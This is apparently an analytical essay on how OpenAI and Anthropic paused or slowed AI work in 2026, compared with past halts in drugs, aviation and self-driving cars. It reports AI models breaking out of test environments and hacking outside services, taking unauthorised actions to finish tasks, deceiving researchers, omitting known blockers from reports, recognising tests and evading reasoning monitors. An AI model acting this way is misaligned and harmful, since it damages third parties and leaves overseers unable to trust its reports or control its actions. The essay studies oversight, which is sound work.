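Doubling means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold improvement. Two such years would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if the company achieves that in one year.

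Anthropic estimated in August that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted figures and calculated a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would be a 76-fold improvement in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two. It's hard to believe anyone can measure AI progress that precisely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

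METR also studied Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

Over the same few weeks, Anthropic revised the warning to investors about this in its share prospectus. On October 26 it wrote that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had happened before. On November 10, as Zinner reported, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its general pace and the models it expected to build, not on what its current models had shown. It did not think its newest released model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Acting on a forecast is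 sensible here, because test results arrive only after the research that produced them. But Anthropic kept some of its forecasts confidential, so outsiders can't fully check its conclusion.

Under the second version of the policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it reached this threshold without the required safeguards, unless the exception for careless competitors applied. Under the third, it has to pursue a list of projects, including ambitious security research, thorough logs of its AI development that other AI systems search for signs of trouble, and systematic tests of how its models behave. It also has to get an outside review of its risk report if the public version leaves out important information. It has to delay only if one of the situations in Appendix A applies, and the first of those applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

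### From pausing to pacing

By then the public argument had moved from pausing to pacing, or slowing down without stopping. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter about pacing the frontier. On September 12, Amodei used the same phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Amodei argued that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 the models could do both, and AI had begun to speed up its own development. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time well.

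The plan had three steps, and Anthropic promised to take only the first on its own, which was to give outside evaluators employee-like access to its work. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. This might need government support because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. The third was to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that, apart from giving evaluators access, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. On his reading, the company also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve itself, the process Amodei wanted to slow.

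Governments have so far added little that could make a company stop. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators. In November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google or Meta, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outsiders test models "where appropriate". But The Next Web reported that the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so the agreement sets no common conditions for a halt.

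On November 30 Anthropic went somewhat further on its own, with the experimental 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. He said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

The rule improves on the older promises because it applies without anyone having to prove that a model is dangerous. Anyone with access to the company's records could also check compliance by counting the days. The main weakness is that the wait is short. If a company finished a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of this research for about 15 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for a 60-day wait and nearly all of the time for a 90-day wait. The company could also keep using its previous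 model during the wait. Because the rule is an experiment, Anthropic has not promised to keep it.

Amodei announced other delays the same day, including the postponed pre-training and a pause in the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic will judge its own progress, and will postpone pre-training again "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

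Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. The November essay gave three reasons: companies can build AI safely, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and AI will bring great benefits. Anthropic has promised to stop only if it no longer believes that safe AI is possible. A company could easily believe that safe AI is possible in principle but that it isn't ready to build the next model safely, and the promise doesn't cover that case.

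Amodei hopes that competitors will copy Anthropic's safety practices, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubted this. He accepted that it sometimes works, but pointed out that Anthropic also encourages its competitors to build more powerful AI faster, and he considered even its best practices "woefully inadequate" for what the companies are racing to build.

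## What happened when AI companies halted work in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their own work at least five times between July and November 2026. Three of the halts came after AI models got into systems they were not supposed to touch. OpenAI dropped a release after bad test results, and Anthropic delayed a training run although no incident had occurred. Nobody outside the two companies compelled these halts, whereas in June a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

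### OpenAI's first pause

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI wrote that it immediately stopped its frontier models from working in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then checked each job separately before letting it resume.

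OpenAI soon had a second reason to slow down. On August 7, after running its own tests, it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

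On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity were still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research, and work on products for customers continued. Forlini reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

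The Critical level was a trigger that OpenAI had published in advance, in April 2025. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But it had imposed the first restrictions right after the attack, before it announced the finding about Astra, so the attack probably mattered at least as much as the finding.

The written threshold still had some effect. When OpenAI found that a model might have crossed it, the company stopped part of the work, as its policy required. But the policy calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards for a Critical model, and some Astra training continued in environments that met the new security rules. OpenAI could reasonably say that those rules were the safeguards, though it wrote them itself and judged whether it had met them, and the federal review of new models was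 voluntary.

OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is about what 20,000 to 75,000 subscribers to OpenAI's $200 plan pay in a month. The estimate excludes the engineers' time and any losses from delayed model training.

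The new monitoring uses computing power for as long as it runs. Other AI systems now watch OpenAI's more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or testing. OpenAI estimated that this adds about 20 percent to the computing power the watched models need to produce output. With a fixed number of chips, the models could produce about 17 percent less (1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83). OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

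OpenAI decided for itself when to continue. It released Astra on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after saying that the model might be Critical. It gave businesses access first so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). As of August 18, the largest planned training run had no restart date. OpenAI later said it had resumed training its most advanced models, but it is unclear whether that includes the largest run.

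### Anthropic's pause

According to Axios, Anthropic said on August 14, four days before OpenAI's announcement, that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

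If the pause began after those reports and lasted at least three weeks, it was under way on August 14. Anthropic may have meant only that its safeguards, once in place, would make a pause unnecessary. Even so, few readers of that statement would have guessed that some training had already stopped.

In one of the incidents, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic said the model had shown "motivated reasoning". It kept treating its surroundings as a simulation despite evidence that it was on the live internet, and it was willing to do harm to finish its task. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that OpenAI had brought in, gave a similar account of OpenAI's models. Redwood thought they were trying to get a high score, not carrying out a longer-term plan.

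This helps explain why both companies stopped reinforcement learning in particular. A model can sometimes earn its reward by cheating or by doing something else its developers never meant to allow, and this then becomes a habit. A pause keeps training from strengthening the habit and gives engineers time to fix the tasks and the scoring, but it doesn't remove the habit from models that already have it.

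Anthropic's own policy did not require it to pause. Since February, the policy has required a delay only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. The British institute could report what it saw, but it has no power to stop an American company from training a model.

The cost of the pause is unknown. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, but it began moving them in April, months before the incidents, so the pause accounts for only part of that expense.

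By early September, Anthropic had resumed most of the training, while some high-risk environments stayed shut. It had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It had also built a system that blocks anything resembling an attempt to escape or exploit a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Like OpenAI, it arranged for METR to review the incidents. An outside reviewer can establish what went wrong more credibly than the company can, but Anthropic resumed most of the training before METR published its findings.

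### OpenAI stops again

On September 20, 33 days after OpenAI described its new security measures, one of its research models gained limited, unauthorized access to the internet (date from TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 and said it had contained the incident.

Under OpenAI's August rules, a serious alert could lead staff to pause the activity involved. This time the company stopped a whole class of work. No published threshold required this, and OpenAI again made the decision alone. Its existing products stayed on sale during the 11-day pause, so the pause probably cost far less than withdrawing them would have.

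Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company also blocked internet access during the training. The exercise also exposed a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, and Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions.

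This is a better way to end a pause than waiting for a set date, since the repairs had to survive an attack first. But OpenAI designed the attack and judged the result. METR and Redwood said in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

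The August pause seems to have failed the test used here, because the same general kind of incident happened again after training resumed. Much the same happened with the Comet and with Waymo's freeway rides. But OpenAI had said in August that the security work was unfinished, and limited internet access is much less serious than breaking into another company. It's too early to say whether the September repairs will last longer.

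It's also hard to say how promptly OpenAI stopped. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its AI agents, as part of a review that began after the Hugging Face attack. If some of that activity happened before July, OpenAI already had records that could have justified stopping sooner.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, while that training was still stopped, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch it in October, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help.

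The model did badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was more likely than earlier models to deceive people, including OpenAI's researchers, and to go beyond what it was supposed to do to complete a task. Gangwar's examples include using apps without permission.

Each fault makes the other more dangerous. Suppose an AI agent is asked to tidy a company's files overnight and deletes some that it had no permission to touch. The owner could restore them from a backup, but won't know to look if the agent leaves the deletion out of its report. The risk grows with the length of the task, because the user sees less of what the agent does and relies more on its report. So the ability to handle longer tasks, the improvement OpenAI most wanted to sell, would also have made these faults more serious.

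Of the five halts, OpenAI's was the clearest case of a company acting on its own test results before anyone outside was hurt. OpenAI found the evidence before any customer had used the model.

No published rule required OpenAI to stop. The thresholds in its Preparedness Framework concern dangerous capabilities, not whether a model lies more than its predecessor. In August, OpenAI had said it now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training, but it did not say how strong that evidence had to be. OpenAI deserves credit for stopping voluntarily, but because no rule required it, the decision is weak evidence of what the company would do with a model that was slightly more honest or much more profitable.

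Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have taken part in the decision to scrap Astra 6.1. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, gave the company "a fair bit of credit". Its main objection was that a private company should not be the one to decide whether its potentially dangerous product reaches the public. That objection holds even if OpenAI was right this time. However, an outside body would need the same test results, which OpenAI's staff produced.

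OpenAI still had products to offer after the halt. It had released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, later that month. It then introduced GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls "our new frontier model for your hardest projects". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the new models' safety tests, is dated November 17, 50 days after the news about GPT-6.1.

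The delay to customers was shorter than 50 days, because GPT-6.1 would not have come out until October. Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new Astra model than they otherwise would have, depending on which day in October OpenAI intended to release it. They then got a later version, so some may have lost nothing.

### A cancelled program or a skipped version?

OpenAI gave up one release, GPT-6.1 Astra, which news reports said it had "canceled" or "scrapped." But it continued to develop and sell the Astra line of models, which was the flagship program. This was therefore not a cancellation as defined here, which requires the company to give up the program.

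OpenAI also kept much of what it had built. Davis (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, a short summary of the *Wall Street Journal* story, says the company would use the same base model for further research. A base model is the result of pre-training, before reinforcement learning and other later stages. If the faults in GPT-6.1 came from those later stages, OpenAI could have kept the base model, the product of its largest training stage, and redone the rest. That would help explain how a successor could arrive so quickly, though OpenAI may equally have been working on GPT-6.2 already.

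It therefore seems more accurate to say that OpenAI skipped a version. This was still a real safety halt, since the company gave up a planned launch because of its test results. But OpenAI gave up much less than Pfizer did when it abandoned torcetrapib, which had no successor seven weeks away.

OpenAI may have come closer to a cancellation with another unreleased model, which never had a public name and played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. Fortune (2026) reported on September 1 that OpenAI had since deactivated it. But it's not clear that OpenAI ever meant to sell the model, so we can't say what the company gave up.

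Whether skipping GPT-6.1 worked depends on whether GPT-6.2 fixed the faults, and the evidence is mixed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's results, in which the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, a problem the system card covers in a section called "Blocker Deception".

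OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because it was less honest than its predecessors, then released GPT-6.2, which was less honest than GPT-6 Astra in at least one respect. That choice might be defensible if the decline was small or if GPT-6.1 was much worse. These results compare GPT-6.2 only with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much OpenAI improved on GPT-6.1.

Mowshowitz also doubts that similar scores mean similar safety. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. In some tests, it was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz thought GPT-6 Astra was already "pretty misaligned", so matching it was a low standard. However, we know about these weaknesses because OpenAI published them.

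### Anthropic's delay without an incident

Anthropic's decision in November was different because nothing had gone wrong. The company put off its next pre-training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. This was roughly what Roon, a pseudonymous commentator whom many people believe to be an OpenAI researcher, had suggested in response to the summer's pauses: "Next time let's do it proactively".

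Anthropic had general worries about its security and safety work, but no test result, incident or policy trigger forced it to delay, and no outsider could have ordered it to. Anthropic will also decide when the delay ends, and it has given no measure of satisfactory progress that outsiders could check.

The delay was partly meant to influence others. Amodei set out five principles for a law on frontier AI, including limits on how fast AI improves itself, and described Anthropic's voluntary steps as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". This makes it hard to separate the delay's direct effect on safety from its value as an example, and Anthropic would probably not want to separate them.

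Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. But outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic lost by this delay, because they don't know whether it would have been ready to start the run in November. If the run was already going to be late, Anthropic may have lost nothing by delaying it. There is no evidence that this was the case, but the main evidence against it is Anthropic's own account.

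Anthropic can still sell its current models and train them further during the delay. As of December 5, the run is still on hold, so nobody can yet say whether the delay will last until the security work is done.

### Publicity, computing power and share offerings

All five halts were convenient for the companies in some way, and sceptics have offered several other explanations for them.

One possible explanation is that the companies wanted to look careful. OpenAI gave Axios the news about Astra first. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter on pacing the frontier, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it within hours. They would have looked foolish if they had then carried on exactly as before.

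Publicity probably had more influence on when and how the companies announced the halts than on whether they stopped work. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their summer pauses after stopping work, and Anthropic seems to have waited weeks to do so. The announcements also drew attention to failures such as deception by a company's next flagship model, and a company that only wanted praise for caution could have found less embarrassing ways to get it.

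A more specific explanation is that OpenAI paused training to save computing power. It was short of chips in September, and a pause could free some for customers, so stopping may have hurt it less than usual, or even helped. But a company pausing mainly to save computing power would be unlikely to add a monitoring system that uses 20 percent more of it. The shortage also can't explain why OpenAI needed to bar internet access and repair its test environments before resuming.

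Saving computing power explains the GPT-6.1 decision less well, because OpenAI had already used the computing power to train the model and would have saved only what it needed to finish and run it. A better commercial explanation is that the company may have been happy to wait for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it says does demanding work with less output, making it cheaper to run. This would have made the decision easier, but the bad test results are still a sufficient reason for it.

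The companies' planned share offerings may have mattered too. Investors might welcome a short pause that prevents another break-in, but dislike a long one that lets customers move to a competitor. This fits the evidence fairly well, since no completed halt is known to have lasted more than several weeks. But quick repairs could also explain the short halts. The September incident suggests that the August pause was too short, and commercial pressure may have been part of the reason.

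A less cynical motive was keeping staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Jain's predecessor. If Freedman is right, employees had some informal influence over the decision, though they could not order a halt.

Even with these motives, the halts would count as safety halts. Evidence of danger prompted the first four, and the companies made changes before continuing or, in the case of GPT-6.1, released a different model. Anthropic's pre-training delay fits the definition less neatly, because the company was responding to a danger it foresaw. The bigger problem is that the companies chose when to stop, what to stop and when to start again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer's changes "a good first step" but wanted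 "predictable" and "verifiable" pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

### The halts compared

Other companies besides OpenAI and Anthropic also had reason to stop. By August, every major AI company had reported cyber incidents, according to Axios. A company can drop an unannounced model without telling anyone, so Google, Meta, xAI or DeepSeek may also have held back models or paused training. The table therefore shows only the halts that companies chose to disclose or could not hide, and may omit others that happened in 2026.

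| Halt | What prompted it | Was the trigger fixed in advance? | Who decided | Known cost | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withdraws two models, June | US government order | No | The government restricted access, and Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone | Both models off sale for a time | A new filter, then a return in stages ending July 1 |
| OpenAI stops some reinforcement learning, announced August 18 | The Hugging Face attack and tests of Astra | Partly, through the Critical level | OpenAI | Two weeks, plus about 20% more computing power for the work it monitors | New security and monitoring, with the largest run still on hold at the time |
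| Anthropic pauses training of unreleased models, disclosed around September 1 | Unauthorised actions by models during tests | No | Anthropic | Several weeks | New controls, with some environments still shut |
| OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models, September 20 | A research model gained limited internet access | No | OpenAI | 11 days | Repairs and attacks by test agents, then a restart on October 1 |
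| OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra, reported September 28 | More deception and unauthorised action in tests | No | OpenAI | One release, replaced 17 to 47 days after its planned date | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic delays pre-training, November | General concern about safety and security | No | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Not over, with a review due in January |

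## Do AI pause commitments resemble the halts that worked?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decided for themselves when to stop and start again. Some of the older halts happened the same way, while others depended on a regulator or an independent committee. The table compares the older cases, with two rows each for the Comet and the 737 MAX because people responded differently to the first crash and the second.

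| Case | Who found the evidence? | Trigger fixed in advance? | Who had stop authority? | Could an outsider compel it? | Cost and substitute | What ended it? | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib, 2006 | Monitoring committee | Partly, through scheduled reviews | Pfizer | Yes, hospitals' ethics boards | Hoped-for sales; Lipitor still selling | Never resumed | Yes |
| Vioxx, 2000–2004 | Monitoring committees | No | Merck | Yes, the FDA, slowly | About $2.5 billion a year; other drugs | Never resumed | No, over four years late |
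| Tysabri, 2005 | Reports of ill patients | No | Biogen and Elan | Yes, the FDA | Sales of a new drug | Patient review and monitoring scheme | Mostly |
| Elevidys, 2025 | Reports of deaths | No | Sarepta | Yes, the FDA | Nearly half of product sales, for about a week | FDA review | Yes |
| Comet, January 1954 | Crash | No | BOAC and the minister | Yes, the government | About ten weeks of flights | Precautions, with the cause unknown | No |
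| Comet, April 1954 | Second crash | No | BOAC and the government | Yes, the government | De Havilland's lead | Redesign | Yes |
| Challenger, 1986 | Thiokol's engineers | No | Thiokol and NASA | Yes, NASA | A launch delay | No halt | No |
| 737 MAX, 2018 | Boeing and the FAA | No | Boeing and the FAA | Yes, the FAA | Deliveries; no substitute | No halt | No |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Crash investigators | No | The FAA | Yes, the FAA | Over $18 billion; no substitute | New software and pilot training | Yes |
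| Google driver assistance, 2012 | Google's cameras | No | Google | No | Very little; a driverless car instead | Never resumed | Yes |
| Uber, 2018 | Fatal crash | No | Uber | Yes, Arizona | Little; ordinary rides | New safety measures | Yes, from the crash onwards |
| Cruise, 2023 | Cruise's staff | No | Cruise | Yes, the California DMV | The whole driverless service | Driverless service never resumed | No, three weeks late |
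| Waymo freeways, May 2026 | Incidents on the road | No | Waymo | Yes, the California DMV | Freeway rides; street rides continued | Corrections that did not hold | No |
| CFCs, 1988 | Outside scientists | Only vaguely, in 1975 | DuPont | Yes, governments | 2 percent of sales; new chemicals | Never resumed | No, years late |
| PFOS, 2000 | University scientists and 3M | No | 3M | Yes, the EPA | 2 percent of sales; a related chemical | Never resumed | No, decades late |
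| Face recognition, 2020 | Outside researchers | No | IBM, Amazon and Microsoft | Only through new laws | Very little | Not over | Unclear |

It's hard to say what harm the face-recognition halts prevented. Seven of the other fifteen responses worked. A few of these verdicts could be reversed. Uber's halt was late if we count from the earlier warnings, and Elevidys went back on sale with much the same limit that Sarepta had already set.

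### What the successes have in common

An outside veto doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures, since somebody outside the company could have compelled a halt in six of the seven successes and in all eight failures. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the Lion Air crash, but it did so only after a second, similar crash less than five months later made it very hard to argue that the aircraft should keep flying until somebody found a common fault. NASA had the power to stop Challenger's launch but wanted to go ahead. So an outside veto seems to help only if the person who holds it sees the evidence, has no stake in continuing and will act without proof of danger.

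An independent committee detected the deaths among patients taking torcetrapib. A similar committee saw more heart problems among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking the comparison drug, but Merck went on selling Vioxx for years. Merck could attribute the difference to a protective effect of the comparison drug, and the committee had no authority over sales. A committee helps most when the comparison leaves only one plausible explanation and when the committee has authority over the activity causing the harm.

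Three of the successful halts cost little because torcetrapib, Google's driver assistance and Uber's test cars had no paying customers. But DuPont and 3M stood to lose only about 2 percent of their sales and still took many years to stop. The MAX grounding was very expensive, and it worked because the FAA ordered it. A low cost probably makes it easier to carry out a decision to stop, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will make that decision.

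Two halts, the first Comet grounding and Waymo's first freeway pause, began promptly but failed. Both ended before anyone had shown that the repair worked. This pattern is partly circular, since a halt counts as a success only if it lasts until the company has fixed the fault. It's still useful because a company can know whether anyone has properly tested the repair, even though it can't be sure at the time that the fault is fixed.

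AI companies rely most on triggers fixed in advance, but the cases provide almost no evidence about these, because only two had anything like one. The torcetrapib trial had scheduled counts of deaths, and that halt worked. DuPont had promised to act on "reputable evidence" and took thirteen years to do so. The experiments with executives and the statistics of drug trials provide better evidence for fixed triggers, and in both, somebody other than the manager helped write the rule.

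### What the cases cannot show

Fifteen cases are too few for much confidence about any one feature. A feature that appeared in five of the seven successes and only two of the eight failures would look like a strong pattern, but chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable about 10 percent of the time. With six unrelated features to check, the probability that at least one would show a split that favourable by chance is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent.

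The cases are also hand-picked, and quiet halts are mostly missing. For example, 100 companies might each discover early on that a program is dangerous. Fifty cancel it, but only two of them disclose why. The other fifty carry on, and ten of them have a disaster that leads to a public inquiry. Someone relying on public records would find ten companies that ignored the warning and two that heeded it, and would conclude that five in six companies ignore warnings, when the true share is half. The records would also omit the forty companies that took the same risk and were lucky.

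Several features often occur together. Torcetrapib had an independent committee, a clean comparison, no sales to lose and a profitable older drug to fall back on, so we can't tell which of these Pfizer needed to stop the program. The paired rows for the Comet and the MAX are more informative than comparisons between industries, because the product, the maker and the regulator stayed the same. In both pairs, a second crash made explanations that cleared the aircraft much less believable. An AI company that wants to stop earlier than that needs some way to measure danger before the first disaster.

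### Can anyone measure the danger?

Pfizer's committee could compare 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib with 51 in the control group. An AI company deciding whether to pause has to rely on indirect evidence, because there are no victims to count before a catastrophe happens.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from tests. It also argues that severe, pervasive misalignment, where models pursue ends their developers did not intend, is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If the models were misaligned, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be at least somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. But it admits that the models might hide more ability than it believes, recognise tests more often than it believes, or change suddenly as they grow larger. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment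 as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models couldn't yet do enough damage. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Some examples Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

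This is a serious problem for a pause commitment, because a trigger is only useful if the measurement behind it changes when the danger grows. If Anthropic considers its models safe mainly because they are too weak to do great harm, that argument gets less convincing with every new model. Anthropic would then have to rely on the evidence about safeguards and behaviour that METR found inadequate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. De Havilland was in a somewhat similar position in 1953, when it believed the Comet's cabin was safe because of a test that had accidentally strengthened the metal.

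The October review was also less independent than a drug trial's committee. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. However, Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR got much more access for its next assessment, which looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was taking out information that could help other developers go faster. Even researchers at the two organisations who had seen this evidence were significantly uncertain about how to interpret it. Drug companies also keep results secret while a trial is running, but the torcetrapib investigators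 published the deaths within a year. Anthropic has a reason to keep its evidence secret for as long as a competitor could use it.

METR had already criticized Anthropic's February report in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, where it judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Neither that review nor the October one obliged Anthropic to stop anything.

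An outside reviewer without any power can still be useful. In July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins after searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company noticed in August, while gathering material for METR, that the search had missed some records. Those records showed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. But for about seven months, it had unknowingly held evidence that might have justified stopping the tests.

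Enforcing a promise to pause if safeguards aren't ready also requires checking which conversations those safeguards cover. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. For most of that time, Anthropic's policy was to pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on what people inside the company are free to tell them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company and the researchers gave very different accounts, and *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press story, includes both.

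OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the accusation included sharing material with an outside AI safety organisation.

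Korbak said OpenAI had given a different reason, the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. They added that they feared OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage staff from disagreeing openly about safety. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

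Both accounts could be largely true. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still pass on something the rules forbid, and OpenAI has good reason to protect details that would help thieves or competitors. Outsiders who don't know what the three shared can't judge whether the company was right to fire them.

The dispute still matters for pause commitments because OpenAI both writes the rules on what employees may tell an evaluator and decides whether someone has broken them. A cautious employee may now tell METR less than the rules allow. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had similar reasons to keep quiet. In a drug trial, an independent statistician gives the committee the results, so no employee has to risk their job to pass them on.

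METR's independence is also disputed. It has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the rules for accountants would probably bar METR from auditing Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

The objection about social ties is weaker than the one about authority. Drug-trial committees also draw on specialists who may know the people running the trial, and METR has twice publicly found Anthropic's arguments inadequate. On authority, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors answer to a government.

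### Who can overrule whom?

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the company's directors. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or block a release, even one that OpenAI's own thresholds would allow. The agreement also requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety questions.

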